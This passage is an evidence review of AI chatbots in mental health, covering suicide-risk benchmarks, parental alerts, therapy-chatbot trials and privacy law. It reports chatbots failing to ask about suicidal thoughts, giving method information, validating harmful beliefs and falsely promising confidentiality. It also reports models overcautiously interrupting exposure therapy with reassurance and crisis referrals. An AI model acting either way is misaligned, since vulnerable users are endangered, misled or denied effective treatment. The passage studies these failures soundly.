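When a test uses one model to play the patient and another to mark the chatbot's answers, the marks need to be checked against human ratings. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) checked an earlier version of the test this way in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*. They simulated 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and three clinicians independently rated each one. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the clinicians agreed with one another at 0.77, and the marking model agreed with the clinicians' majority view at 0.81.

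The judge found that in half of the conversations the chatbot did not ask whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe. The true share may be slightly higher, because when the judge and the clinicians disagreed on this item, the judge more often rated the chatbot favorably. In 23 percent of conversations, the chatbot did not suggest both professional care and a trusted person. In 12 percent, it did not name a specific 24-hour crisis service, and in two conversations it gave information about suicide methods.

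A chatbot can ask someone whether they are thinking of killing themselves, so the first failure, not asking, is not due to the limits of text. A chatbot that has not asked must guess how serious the danger is, and may offer a hotline to someone who is merely sad or breathing exercises to someone with a suicide plan.

The judge agreed closely with clinicians, but it identified only 77 to 85 percent of the ratings they had marked as having high potential for harm, depending on which model acted as judge. The clinicians disagreed with each other about a quarter of the time, and their most common disagreement was also the starkest, in which one called a chatbot's behaviour best practice and another called it potentially harmful. They also found the simulated users' writing only somewhat realistic. VERA-MH evaluates only the chatbot's text, so its scores do not account for a pop-up with a hotline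 number or a human reviewer who steps in.

The two benchmarks would sometimes score the same reply differently. VERA-MH marks a chatbot down for offering resources in an overwhelming way, and a reply could easily do that while earning points on DistressBench.

### Companion chatbots do much worse

The article's criticism fits companion chatbots better than general assistants. Liao and colleagues, most of whom work for Singapore's media and technology regulator, ran 960 simulated 20-turn conversations through the chatbots' public interfaces. Half involved suicidal thoughts without a plan, and half involved explicit planning. The researchers used a model to count harmful behaviours, such as validating a harmful belief or taking the place of professional care.

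| Product | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviours |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "bully cheerleader" character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, best-friend character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The companion products had a crisis referral rate of 5.4 percent, compared with 82.9 percent for the general assistants. Referral is the only response the article allows a chatbot, and the companions mostly failed to provide it. The therapist character did worst, although its label is the most likely to attract someone looking for treatment.

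Grok's results show that recognising a crisis is not enough. Grok, a general assistant, fully recognised the crisis in 85 percent of conversations, yet had one of the highest rates of harm. It also did worse when the danger was clearer, with five or more harmful behaviours in 65 percent of its conversations about suicidal thoughts and in all of those about planning. For GPT-5.5, the figure was 23 percent in conversations about suicidal thoughts and 10 percent in those about planning.

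The method is unlikely to have produced differences this large, but the exact rates are less certain. Six outside experts reviewed the definitions of harmful behaviour, but that doesn't show whether the judge's verdicts on the conversations were right. The judge was an OpenAI model and might have favoured GPT-5.5, though it rated Claude as even safer.

### What companies changed after the lawsuits

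OpenAI's first visible change after the Raine lawsuit was to let parents link their account to a teenager's and receive safety notifications, as OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) announced on 29 September 2025. Jackson's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens* (2025) explains that automated software flags a possible risk of self-harm, trained staff review the exchange, and if they find signs of acute distress, they may alert the parents by email, text message or push notification.

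OpenAI's parental controls are close to what Adam Raine's parents say was missing, but the Raines might not have used them. Parents have to link their account to their teenager's, and the Raines thought of ChatGPT as a study tool. Teenagers can also turn the controls off, according to Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025).

A month later OpenAI described changes to the model itself. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says more than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal replies, rating real ones or advising on the approach. Experts compared 630 replies to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and found 52 percent fewer undesirable ones from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, the model Raine had used. On an automated test of replies to users who express an intent to harm themselves, reported in OpenAI's *Addendum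 to GPT-5 system card*, the updated model scored 0.933, up from 0.874 for the previous GPT-5, so it failed about half as often. OpenAI wrote and ran these tests, and its experts agreed only 71 to 77 percent of the time about whether a reply was desirable, so a different set of experts would have judged some replies differently.

The same announcement gave the first official figures on how common such conversations are. OpenAI estimated that in a given week, 0.15 percent of ChatGPT users have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", which Bentley and colleagues put at roughly 1.2 million people. OpenAI also estimated that about 0.05 percent of messages showed suicidal thoughts or intent, whether openly or by implication. It warned that the estimates could change materially as it improved its methods. Because the figures are based on what people write,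 they don't show how many are in danger. Some people joke or write fiction, and others never mention their plans. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) still based its estimates on these figures in September 2026.

In May 2026 OpenAI extended its alerts to cover adult users. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how a user can name one adult, who must accept the role within a week. If software detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to do so in under an hour. If they agree that it is serious, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up. The message includes advice on how to check in but no details from the chat.

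Trusted Contact contradicts the article's claim of "exactly one thing", though it does less than a therapist would. It can contact only one person, who may be asleep, and an hour is a long time in an acute crisis. It also depends on users preparing for a crisis. NPR looked for the setting and reported that someone already in crisis might struggle with it.

Other companies have taken different approaches. In November 2025, Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters. Anthropic's Claude app uses a classifier to show a banner with crisis contacts when a conversation seems to involve suicide.

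In October 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report that ChatGPT's alerts to parents had not worked as intended. The same week, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that the non-profit Common Sense Media had tested the teenagers' version extensively and found that it failed in five key areas. An alert system that does not send alerts may be worse than none if parents trust it and stop watching.

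### Why alerts produce so many false alarms

Companies cannot simply alert somebody whenever their software detects a risk, because suicidal planning is rare among users. Suppose a company runs a detector on a million users in a week, of whom 1,500 (0.15 percent) are at risk. The detector has a sensitivity of 90 percent, meaning it flags 90 percent of the people at risk, and a specificity of 99 percent, meaning it correctly ignores 99 percent of everyone else.

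Among one million users, 1,500 of them at risk of suicide, a system that flags 90 percent of those at risk would find 1,350 and miss 150. If it also wrongly flagged 1 percent of the other 998,500 users, it would raise 9,985 false alarms. Only 1,350 of its 11,335 alerts, or about one in eight, would be correct.

Small changes in specificity matter a great deal:

| Specificity | People correctly flagged | False alarms | Share of alerts that are right |
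|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1,350 | 49,925 | 3% |
| 99% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 99.9% | 1,350 | 999 | 57% |
| 99.99% | 1,350 | 100 | 93% |

A company can usually reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before its software flags anyone, but then it misses more of the people at risk. OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote to its estimates, comparing the problem to screening for a rare disease. In August 2025 OpenAI had admitted the opposite error, saying its classifier underestimated how serious some content was and failed to block it.

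Human review is a second test that can remove many of the false alarms. If reviewers dismissed 90 percent of them and wrongly dismissed 5 percent of the real cases, 56 percent of the remaining alerts would be right. But the detector in the example would produce about nine million flags a week among the roughly 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had when OpenAI published its estimate. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take around 19,000 full-time staff. OpenAI has far fewer flags to review if it checks only accounts with an alert set up, but its capacity may already be too small. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a tiny team could not keep up with the disturbing content in users' messages.

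The software can also wait for repeated signs before acting. If a second check were as accurate as the first and independent of it, about 92 percent of the people flagged by both would be at risk. In practice the checks would not be independent, because a novelist writing about suicide would set off both. Still, the rarity of suicidal planning is a good reason not to telephone a family about one ambiguous message, but a much weaker reason to do nothing after hundreds. In the Raine case, the software allegedly flagged 377 messages from one user.

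The tolerable number of false alarms depends on what an alert does. If it leads a parent to ask their child how they are, one correct alert in eight seems acceptable. HLTH's *OpenAI Introduces Parental Controls With Mental Health Notifications* (2025) reports that OpenAI accepts occasional false alarms to parents for this sort of reason. The same rate would be indefensible if every alert sent the police to somebody's home. Even alerts to parents reduce a teenager's privacy, and a teenager who expects one may stop confiding in anything that could send it.

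### How well people do

Clinicians are much worse at predicting suicide than the article implies when it compares chatbots with a therapist who carries out a "comprehensive risk assessment". *Accuracy of Clinician Predictions of Future Self-Harm* (Woodford and colleagues, 2019) combined eight studies of 22,499 patients whom clinicians had classified without a formal scale. The clinicians identified 31 percent of the patients who went on to harm themselves again, and only 22 percent of the patients they had called high-risk did so. *Risk Factors for Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* (Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 365 studies from 50 years and found that known risk factors predicted suicidal behaviour only slightly better than chance.

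These figures undermine the idea that chatbots fail because they can't make accurate predictions and clinicians can. They don't show that a chatbot would predict any better, and the detector in the worked example had an easier task, since it looked for people who were already writing about suicide, whereas the clinicians were forecasting what patients would do later. Woodford and colleagues recommend basing care on patients' needs rather than their predicted risk. A chatbot could do the same by asking every user who mentions suicide about their safety and offering each of them a way to reach a person.

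That route often leads to a helpline, and the evidence on helplines is encouraging but limited. Gould and colleagues (2007) assessed 1,085 suicidal callers to American crisis lines. The callers became less suicidal during the call, and those the researchers reached again some weeks later were less hopeless. The study had no comparison group, so some callers might have improved anyway. Mishara and colleagues (2007) monitored 2,611 calls to 14 centres and found that helpers did not systematically assess the risk of suicide and that some of their responses were unacceptable. The chatbots in Bentley and colleagues' study also failed at assessing suicide risk.

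Unlike a general assistant, a helpline offers a person who can stay on the line and send help. But this benefits only people who call. The benchmarks score whether a chatbot gave the number, and because their users are simulated, they can't measure whether a person would call it.

Some people also tell a chatbot what they hide from everyone else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, parents or best friend, and who later died by suicide. Her therapist could have done everything on the article's list but did not know it was needed.

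## Whether chatbots can assess and treat mental illness

Outside a crisis, a clinician has to diagnose a patient before treating them. Captain Compliance argues that chatbots cannot make the diagnosis. It says much less about whether they can provide treatment and cites no clinical trials, although researchers had run dozens by the time it was published.

### What a diagnosis draws on

Clinicians diagnose mental illness from interviews, standard questionnaires, observation, medical records, and information from relatives and previous clinicians. Captain Compliance says that chatbots "have access to none of this", except for any medical history the user volunteers.

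Questionnaires are the clearest example of an assessment that a chatbot can give. The Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9), the usual one for depression, has nine questions about symptoms over the past two weeks, such as low mood, poor sleep and thoughts of being better off dead. The patient answers each from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), for a total of 0 to 27, and clinicians usually follow up a total of 10 or more. The GAD-7 is a similar questionnaire for anxiety, with seven questions. Patients often fill in these forms alone in a waiting room, so having a chatbot ask the questions loses little. *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*, a systematic review, found 18 studies, some of them on chatbots built to administer such questionnaires.

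A score alone cannot establish a diagnosis, though, because someone whose mother died three weeks ago, someone with an underactive thyroid and someone with major depression could all score 16. To tell them apart, a clinician asks when the symptoms began, what else was happening and whether the patient drinks or takes drugs. The clinician also asks about past periods of hardly needing sleep and feeling unstoppable, which would suggest bipolar disorder. A chatbot can ask these questions too, and it could follow a published script for a structured diagnostic interview. It cannot order the blood test that would reveal the thyroid problem, but it can tell the user to request one.

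The article is more convincing about observation and relatives. A clinician may notice that a patient speaks unusually slowly, has lost weight or smells of alcohol. Information from relatives matters most in illnesses that distort patients' view of themselves, but a chatbot normally receives only the patient's version. Someone in a manic episode may report feeling better than ever, while their sister reports that they have not slept for four nights and have emptied their savings account.

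### How accurately chatbots assess people

Most evidence on chatbots' accuracy comes from written cases rather than patients. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in studies of such cases, chatbots both overestimated and underestimated how ill the person was compared with professionals' assessments. The quality of replies also varied widely across 14 popular chatbots.

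Models do better on narrow tasks. *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry* describes a test in which a model with access to clinical guidelines chose the next treatment for bipolar depression. It picked suitable treatments about as often as expert clinicians did, and poor ones less often than community clinicians did. But choosing a treatment for someone already diagnosed with bipolar depression is much easier than recognizing the illness in a user who wants to talk about insomnia. The same review reports substantial gaps in leading models' consistency and safety, particularly when managing a case over several turns.

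The article also says that chatbots cannot triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs help and what kind. Some evidence supports this. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 could judge which moments in therapy called for a crisis response. The three models did not all agree in 70.8 percent of cases, so at least one was wrong in each of those. The cases were unusually confusing, however, because the patients were describing past dangers as if they were happening now.

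Good triage also includes catching physical illness. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a study by Rachel Draelos and colleagues in which 16 physicians evaluated 888 chatbot answers to realistic medical questions. They rated 21.6 percent of Claude's answers and 43.2 percent of Llama's as problematic, and 13.5 percent of GPT-4o's as unsafe. The questions covered internal medicine, women's health and children's health, so these are not error rates for psychiatry. But they suggest that users should not rely on a chatbot to rule out a physical cause of their symptoms.

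Chatbots can sometimes distinguish grief from depression when given a good description, so the evidence above does not support the article's flat statement that they "cannot." *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (Leung, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes the clinical usefulness and safety of general-purpose models as still uncertain, which fits the evidence better.

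### Knowing when not to answer

According to the article, chatbots are "maximally confident when they should be most uncertain", because a language model writes as fluently on subjects where it is unreliable as on those where it is reliable. Clinicians learn the limits of their expertise and refer patients to others when they reach them, which the article says chatbots "by design" cannot reliably do.

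The point about fluency is fair, since readers can learn little from a confident tone. But researchers can measure whether a model declines questions it can't answer correctly, and models differ widely in how often they do. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, lets models decline to answer hard factual questions. Among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, the firm counts how often it guessed instead of declining.

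| Model | Guessed when it could not answer correctly |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |

The firm published the first three figures in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and the last in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). A model that declines 96 percent of the time when it lacks the answer is not maximally confident, so the way language models work does not make overconfidence inevitable. The article's description fits GPT-6.2 Astra better, though even that model declined about two in five of the questions it could not answer.

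These rates don't measure how many questions each model can answer correctly. Suppose one model answers 70 out of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59 percent of the other 30. It gives about 18 wrong answers, so 80 percent of its answers are right. Another model answers only 50 correctly but guesses wrongly on 4 percent of the rest, which is two wrong answers, so 96 percent of its answers are right. The first model answers more questions correctly, but a user who cannot check the answers might be safer with the second.

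Uncertainty about a patient is also different from uncertainty about a fact. A model might answer every textbook question about thyroid disease correctly and still be unable to tell whether a particular user has it. It then needs to ask more questions or suggest a doctor, which a factual quiz does not test. Guo and colleagues also found that models that had declined to answer often reversed that decision after the user made a wrong suggestion.

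### The Therabot trial

The best-known evidence that a chatbot based on a large language model can treat mental illness comes from a trial of Therabot, a chatbot that Dartmouth built for therapy. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (*Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, 2025) used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults across the United States who had significant symptoms of major depression or generalised anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned the participants to four weeks of Therabot or to a waiting list. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) says the trial consisted of 106 people, but that is only the number who received Therabot.

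Among Therabot users, symptoms fell by about 51 percent for depression, 31 percent for anxiety and 19 percent for eating-disorder concerns, according to SmarterArticles. Those percentages overstate Therabot's effect because they don't subtract the improvement among people on the waiting list. After four weeks, depressed participants' PHQ-9 scores had fallen by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points without it, so only about 3.5 points of the drop can be attributed to being in the Therabot group.

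Trials often express such a difference as an effect size, which is the difference divided by a measure of how widely people's scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The Therabot trial reported effect sizes of roughly 0.6 to 0.9 across the three conditions, which is impressive for four weeks of treatment.

However, the trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, so it cannot separate the effect of the therapy from that of expectation, attention or having something to do each day. People who get a new treatment expect to feel better, and participants rated their own symptoms. Clinicians also monitored participants and could step in, so the result might not carry over to a chatbot that people use alone. The public cannot use Therabot because it is still a research prototype.

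### What the trials show together

Several meta-analyses, which combine the results of many trials, find that chatbots reduce depression somewhat and usually do less for anxiety. The authors chose different trials:

- Gong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots*, included only chatbots that deliver cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) to adults with at least mild symptoms.
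- Sohn, Ha and colleagues, in *Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots* (2026), accepted chatbots of almost any kind.
- Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, looked at AI-based CBT chatbots.
- *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* pooled trials of AI chatbots for depression.

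| Meta-analysis | Trials | Effect on depression | Effect on anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | 29 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Sohn and colleagues | 39 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 10 | 0.40 | Not significant |
| *Therapeutic Interaction Features* | 11 | 0.46 (possibly zero) | Not pooled |

An effect size of 0.31 means the average chatbot user does better than about 62 percent of the comparison group. At 0.55, the figure is 71 percent. If chatbots had no effect, it would be 50 percent.

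Sohn and colleagues probably found a smaller effect on depression partly because of the trials they included. Fifteen of the 39 trials tested people who had not been selected for any mental-health problem and so had little room to improve. Some of the chatbots had other purposes, such as teaching women about fertility or improving the smiles and speech of people with Parkinson's disease. The effect on depression was larger among people who had symptoms.

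The results also vary a lot from trial to trial. Gong and colleagues calculated that the true effect on depression in a new setting could plausibly range from a very large benefit (1.23) to a slight worsening (0.13 in the other direction). In *Therapeutic Interaction Features*, the confidence interval for even the average effect runs from a large benefit to a slight harm. That review also reports a P value of 0.01, which doesn't fit the interval because it would normally indicate a clear effect.

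Most of these trials tested chatbots that work differently from ChatGPT. In 31 of Sohn and colleagues' 39 trials, the chatbot chose its replies from a prewritten set, and 16 of Gong and colleagues' 29 trials used chatbots that follow fixed rules. A chatbot limited to prewritten replies cannot make up a schedule for stopping an antidepressant, but it can still choose the wrong reply. Gong and colleagues found no clear difference in benefit between rule-based chatbots (0.59 for depression) and AI-based ones (0.52), so there is little sign yet that more fluent chatbots work better as treatment.

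The article therefore makes chatbots as a class look worse than they are by omitting these trials. But the trials provide little support for the general assistants and companions that the article mostly criticises.

### Dropout, follow-up and comparison with therapy

On average, 22 percent of participants dropped out of the trials that Gong and colleagues reviewed, and the share who completed the programme ranged from 2.8 to 94 percent. Sixteen of the 29 trials analysed only the people who finished. This makes a treatment look more effective than it is if the people it doesn't help are the ones who leave. For example, if 78 of 100 people finish and improve by 4 points on average, while the 22 who leave do not improve, the average for everyone who started is 3.1 points.

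Few trials checked whether the benefit lasted. Nine trials in Gong and colleagues' analysis measured depression again later, mostly within three months, and found a smaller effect of 0.32. For anxiety, the later effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. An earlier meta-analysis of 18 trials by Zhong and colleagues (2024) found no substantial effect on either after three months, as Suhas and colleagues note. A treatment that helps for eight weeks may still be worth having, but because depression often returns, it does less than its headline figure suggests.

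Surprisingly, chatbots did slightly better against "active" comparisons (0.60 for depression) than against waiting lists or no treatment (0.49). The difference could easily be chance, and Gong and colleagues count usual care, placebos and attention alone as active, so the result does not show that chatbots beat other treatments.

*The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a review of earlier reviews, summarises Zhong and colleagues' analysis as showing that chatbots reduce depression about as much as face-to-face therapy does over a short period. But the comparison groups in the analysis's 18 trials mostly got books, information, a place on a waiting list or nothing. Two got usual care, which may have included some therapy, but none is listed as getting a course of sessions with a therapist. To establish that a chatbot is as good as a therapist, researchers would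 have to assign similar patients to one or the other.

The evidence is poor throughout. Gong and colleagues rated their certainty as low for most results and very low for long-term anxiety. According to SmarterArticles, 35 of the 39 trials in Sohn and colleagues' analysis had a high risk of bias, mainly because participants inevitably know whether they are talking to a chatbot.

There is very little evidence about teenagers such as Adam Raine. Gong and colleagues included only adults, as did the Therabot trial. Sohn and colleagues' analysis includes a 12-week trial of the chatbot Woebot with only 17 depressed and anxious adolescents.

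### A therapy chatbot compared with ChatGPT

*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared a purpose-built therapy chatbot with a general assistant in a small trial. In one group, 44 adults used ChatMind, an app that provides solution-focused therapy, a brief treatment in which the patient works towards small practical steps. Another 60 talked to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and 43 used neither. Both chatbot groups were supposed to have three conversations a week for three weeks.

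ChatMind and ChatGPT users both improved more on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, than people who got neither chatbot, by 0.47 and 0.44 respectively. Neither group improved significantly on anxiety, wellbeing or a second depression questionnaire, so whether the chatbots helped depends on the scale used. The two chatbots did not differ significantly on any measure.

In the trial, ChatGPT ran mainly on GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine used. The result is still compatible with his parents' allegations. The trial excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment, and participants had to talk for only about half an hour a week, whereas Raine allegedly spent hours a day on the service while suicidal. The same model could cheer up a mildly unhappy adult and endanger a desperate teenager. Kuta and colleagues report no safety incidents, but only 104 people used a chatbot, so a serious incident that affects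 1 percent of users would have about a one-in-three chance of not showing up.

The trial is also too small to show that special design adds nothing. Kuta and colleagues planned it as a pilot and calculated its minimum size to detect a very large effect of 1.24. Only 39 percent of the ChatMind group completed every session, compared with 62 percent of the ChatGPT group. Those rates are not strictly comparable, because the researchers could track use of ChatMind, while ChatGPT users confirmed their own sessions each week. ChatMind's parent company also owns the wellbeing app through which the researchers recruited some participants.

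If larger trials also found that purpose-built products are no more effective than general assistants for mental-health support, the case for replacing general assistants with them would depend on whether they are safer.

### How common the harms are

Trials designed to measure benefit provide little evidence about harm, and the literature on harm rarely shows how often it happens. Diel and colleagues reviewed 119 papers on how chatbots based on large language models might damage mental health. They list 22 types of harm, but the list comes from the 32 papers that are purely conceptual, such as commentaries and theoretical articles. Thirteen of these mention threats to privacy, and twelve mention invented information. Some types of harm appear in only one paper, including the worry that having too many chatbots to choose from will overwhelm people. Two papers discuss "therapeutic misconception",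 in which users overestimate a chatbot's ability to help them. This is very close to Captain Compliance's therapeutic illusion.

Another 29 papers report research on people using chatbots for mental-health support, or on how chatbots respond to requests for it. Eighteen of them tested chatbots with written prompts, and only two studied conversations between patients and chatbots. A written prompt can show that a chatbot gives bad advice, but a real user might ignore that advice. The only survey in the review to address this suggests that harmful content seldom affects regular users, though a survey would miss anyone who had died. Diel and colleagues conclude that nobody has measured how much damage harmful replies do.

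It is also unclear whether chatbot use causes some of these harms or results from them. In one study of 3,843 adolescents described in the review, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety and depression. Diel and colleagues deliberately left out papers on benefits and warn against reading their review as evidence that chatbots do more harm than good.

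Researchers often fail to look for harm. A 2025 review by Gaus and colleagues, cited by Suhas and colleagues, examined 114 studies of AI systems that interact directly with people seeking mental-health support. Only 18 percent of the studies had a protocol for detecting acute risks such as self-harm, and only 16 percent checked the system's output for harmful replies. Without a protocol for detecting risk, a research team might not notice a participant writing that they planned to kill themselves, and could then truthfully report that it had recorded no incidents.

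Those percentages describe published studies, not the products people use. The same caution applies to the widely repeated claim that only 16 percent of chatbots based on large language models have undergone rigorous clinical testing. SmarterArticles traced the figure to a 2025 review by Hua and colleagues, which found that 16 percent of published studies of such chatbots had tested whether symptoms improved. Across all 160 studies in the review, including those of older scripted chatbots, the share was 47 percent. The share of products on sale that have been tested this way is probably lower than 16 percent, because untested apps are less likely to appear in published studies.

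### When caution gets in the way of treatment

The chatbots in the article fail by giving users too much of what they want. Suhas and colleagues describe the opposite failure, in which a model sounds so anxious and is so protective that it disrupts treatment. They studied prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder in which the patient describes a traumatic memory aloud, in detail and in the present tense, while the therapist helps them stay with it. People with the disorder tend to avoid such memories, which prolongs their fear. By staying with the memory, they learn that it is painful but not dangerous.

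The researchers gave four models 250 moments from invented therapy sessions, and three other models scored the replies. In one, a patient reliving a car crash describes sitting frozen in front of oncoming traffic. A therapist following the treatment would only ask how distressed the patient feels, then let them continue. Qwen 3.5 told the patient they were safe in the room and asked them to take a slow breath. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did much the same and also suggested contacting emergency services or a crisis line if the patient could not keep themselves safe.

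Breathing exercises and reassurance are wrong here because they calm the patient, which interrupts the memory and teaches the patient that it was too dangerous to face. Three of the four models used the phrase "you are safe" in 34 to 42 percent of their replies. The judges also flagged 274 cases in which a model brought up crisis services during an exercise that did not call for them, and 49 in which Gemini treated a memory as a current emergency.

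The models nearly always acknowledged the patient's distress, but how well their replies suited the treatment depended on the model and on how distressed the patient was:

| Model | Appropriate replies, routine moments | Appropriate replies, near-crisis moments |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 83% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 78% | 61% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 75% | 48% |

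Suhas and colleagues put more emphasis on a further drop, to between 22 and 33 percent for three of the models, at moments of "imminent risk". That result rests on only six moments, which an AI model had classified as imminent risk. At least one seems to be misclassified, since the patient was remembering a past hostage situation. For Claude, the paper gives 72 percent in one table and 33 percent in another.

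No clinician checked the scores, which varied widely between the AI judges. Appropriateness averaged 52 percent when scored by Claude Opus 4.6 and 90 percent when scored by GPT-5.4, apparently because GPT-5.4 rated the replies as ordinary supportive conversation. Rating them that way would miss the problem the study was meant to detect.

In a second experiment, the same four models did cognitive restructuring, the CBT technique of examining the evidence for a distressing thought. All of them did well on 146 ordinary exercises. The researchers then took 29 exercises about everyday matters such as housework or sleep and added a statement of distress, such as the person having thoughts of hurting themselves. GPT-OSS-20B often left the exercise unfinished. Claude usually completed it, but in 31 percent of cases at least one judge objected to something it had added for safety, typically a closing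 question about whether the person was all right. Gemini and Qwen did the exercises as before, and the paper calls them robust.

That scoring is hard to defend. Clinicians ask about thoughts of self-harm when a patient mentions them, and a chatbot that fails to ask loses points on VERA-MH, the suicide-risk benchmark. By that standard, Claude's check was good practice, and Gemini and Qwen may have missed a warning.

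The second experiment also weakens the paper's explanation that safety training disrupts therapy in general by rewarding models for soothing and protecting users. Gemini and Qwen often interrupted the exposure exercises but hardly ever added safety messages to the CBT ones, while Claude did roughly the reverse. If safety training were the common cause, one would expect the same models to be overcautious in both. The researchers also could not isolate the effect of safety training because they had no versions of the same model with and without it to compare.

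Still, the exposure results show that making a chatbot more cautious does not always make it a better therapist. Sycophancy and misplaced reassurance may both come from a habit of relieving discomfort immediately, although treatment sometimes requires patients to tolerate it for a while.

The right amount of caution depends on the product. A chatbot built for prolonged exposure therapy would have to let patients become upset, and its makers would need to screen them first and have somebody available if a session went badly. A general assistant has no information about whether its user has been screened or has help available. If someone alone at night types out a memory of an assault to ChatGPT, a reply that helps them calm down and mentions a crisis line is probably right.

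## Whether conversations with a chatbot are confidential

Someone who types a memory of an assault to ChatGPT leaves a written record of it on OpenAI's computers. A therapist's notes are a record too, but the law restricts who can read them. Captain Compliance argues that users wrongly assume a chatbot's records have the same protection. This is one of the best-supported parts of its argument, but its claim that no law requires a company to tell users about a data breach goes too far.

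"Confidential" can refer to any of four protections:

- Confidentiality is a professional's duty not to reveal what a patient tells them. A therapist who breaks it can lose their licence.
- Privilege is a rule of evidence that lets a patient keep such conversations out of court. The US Supreme Court recognised it for psychotherapy in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), which covers licensed psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers.
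- Data protection is the law on what an organisation may do with personal information, including how long it may keep it and whom it may give it to.
- Security means the measures, such as encryption, that keep out people who have no permission to see the information.

Conversations with a general assistant or a companion chatbot have no professional confidentiality, because no licensed professional takes part, and psychotherapy privilege does not cover them. They have some data protection, which varies by state, and whatever security the company provides. A company with excellent security can still sell the data it holds or hand it over under a court order.

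### What the therapist characters promised

In the consumer groups' test of Character.AI, the researcher asked each of the five characters whether it would share what the user told it. Hengesbach and Winters report that all five said they would not without the user's consent. One promised that everything would stay "just between you and me" and called the conversation "entirely confidential".

The psychiatrist character added that it might break confidentiality if it believed someone was at risk of harm. Real psychiatrists follow a similar rule, so this may have been the most convincing of the five answers. But no psychiatrist was judging the risk, and the character could not have warned anyone.

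Character.AI's terms gave the company the right to distribute, "commercialize and otherwise use" everything users submitted. The company also collected birthdates, general locations and, from people who used certain talk features, voice data. It displayed a notice at the bottom of the screen that everything being said was fiction. A user could easily take this to mean that the therapist was invented and still assume the service kept the chats private.

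A language model playing a therapist continues the text as a therapist would, and therapists promise confidentiality, so it can produce false promises without anyone at the company deciding that it should. Nothing in that process checks the reply against the privacy policy. Hengesbach and Winters fault Character.AI for not adding software to recognise questions about privacy and answer them accurately.

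### HIPAA and its limits

HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, protects information only when insurers, health-care providers that bill electronically or their contractors hold it. It protects a patient's description of panic attacks in a hospital's messaging system, but not the same words typed into ChatGPT on the patient's own account. The main exception is a chatbot that a clinic provides to its patients, because the developer then works as the clinic's contractor.

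Captain Compliance is therefore right that HIPAA doesn't reach most consumer chatbots. But it concludes that there is no legal requirement of confidentiality, no right to control one's data, no limit on selling it and no duty to report a breach. Other laws can also provide each of these protections. For example, a therapist who takes only cash may fall outside HIPAA and still owe patients confidentiality under state law. The article also contradicts itself by listing state laws that let people delete their data and opt out of its sale.

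### Whether companies must report a breach

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has had a Health Breach Notification Rule since 2009 specifically for companies that HIPAA does not cover. The FTC expanded its definitions in 2024. A company must notify people if:

1. it offers a "personal health record", meaning an electronic record of identifiable health information that can technically draw on more than one source and is managed mainly for the individual;
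2. somebody acquires unsecured information from that record without the person's authorisation.

The company then has 60 days to tell the people affected. If there are 500 or more of them, it must also tell the FTC.

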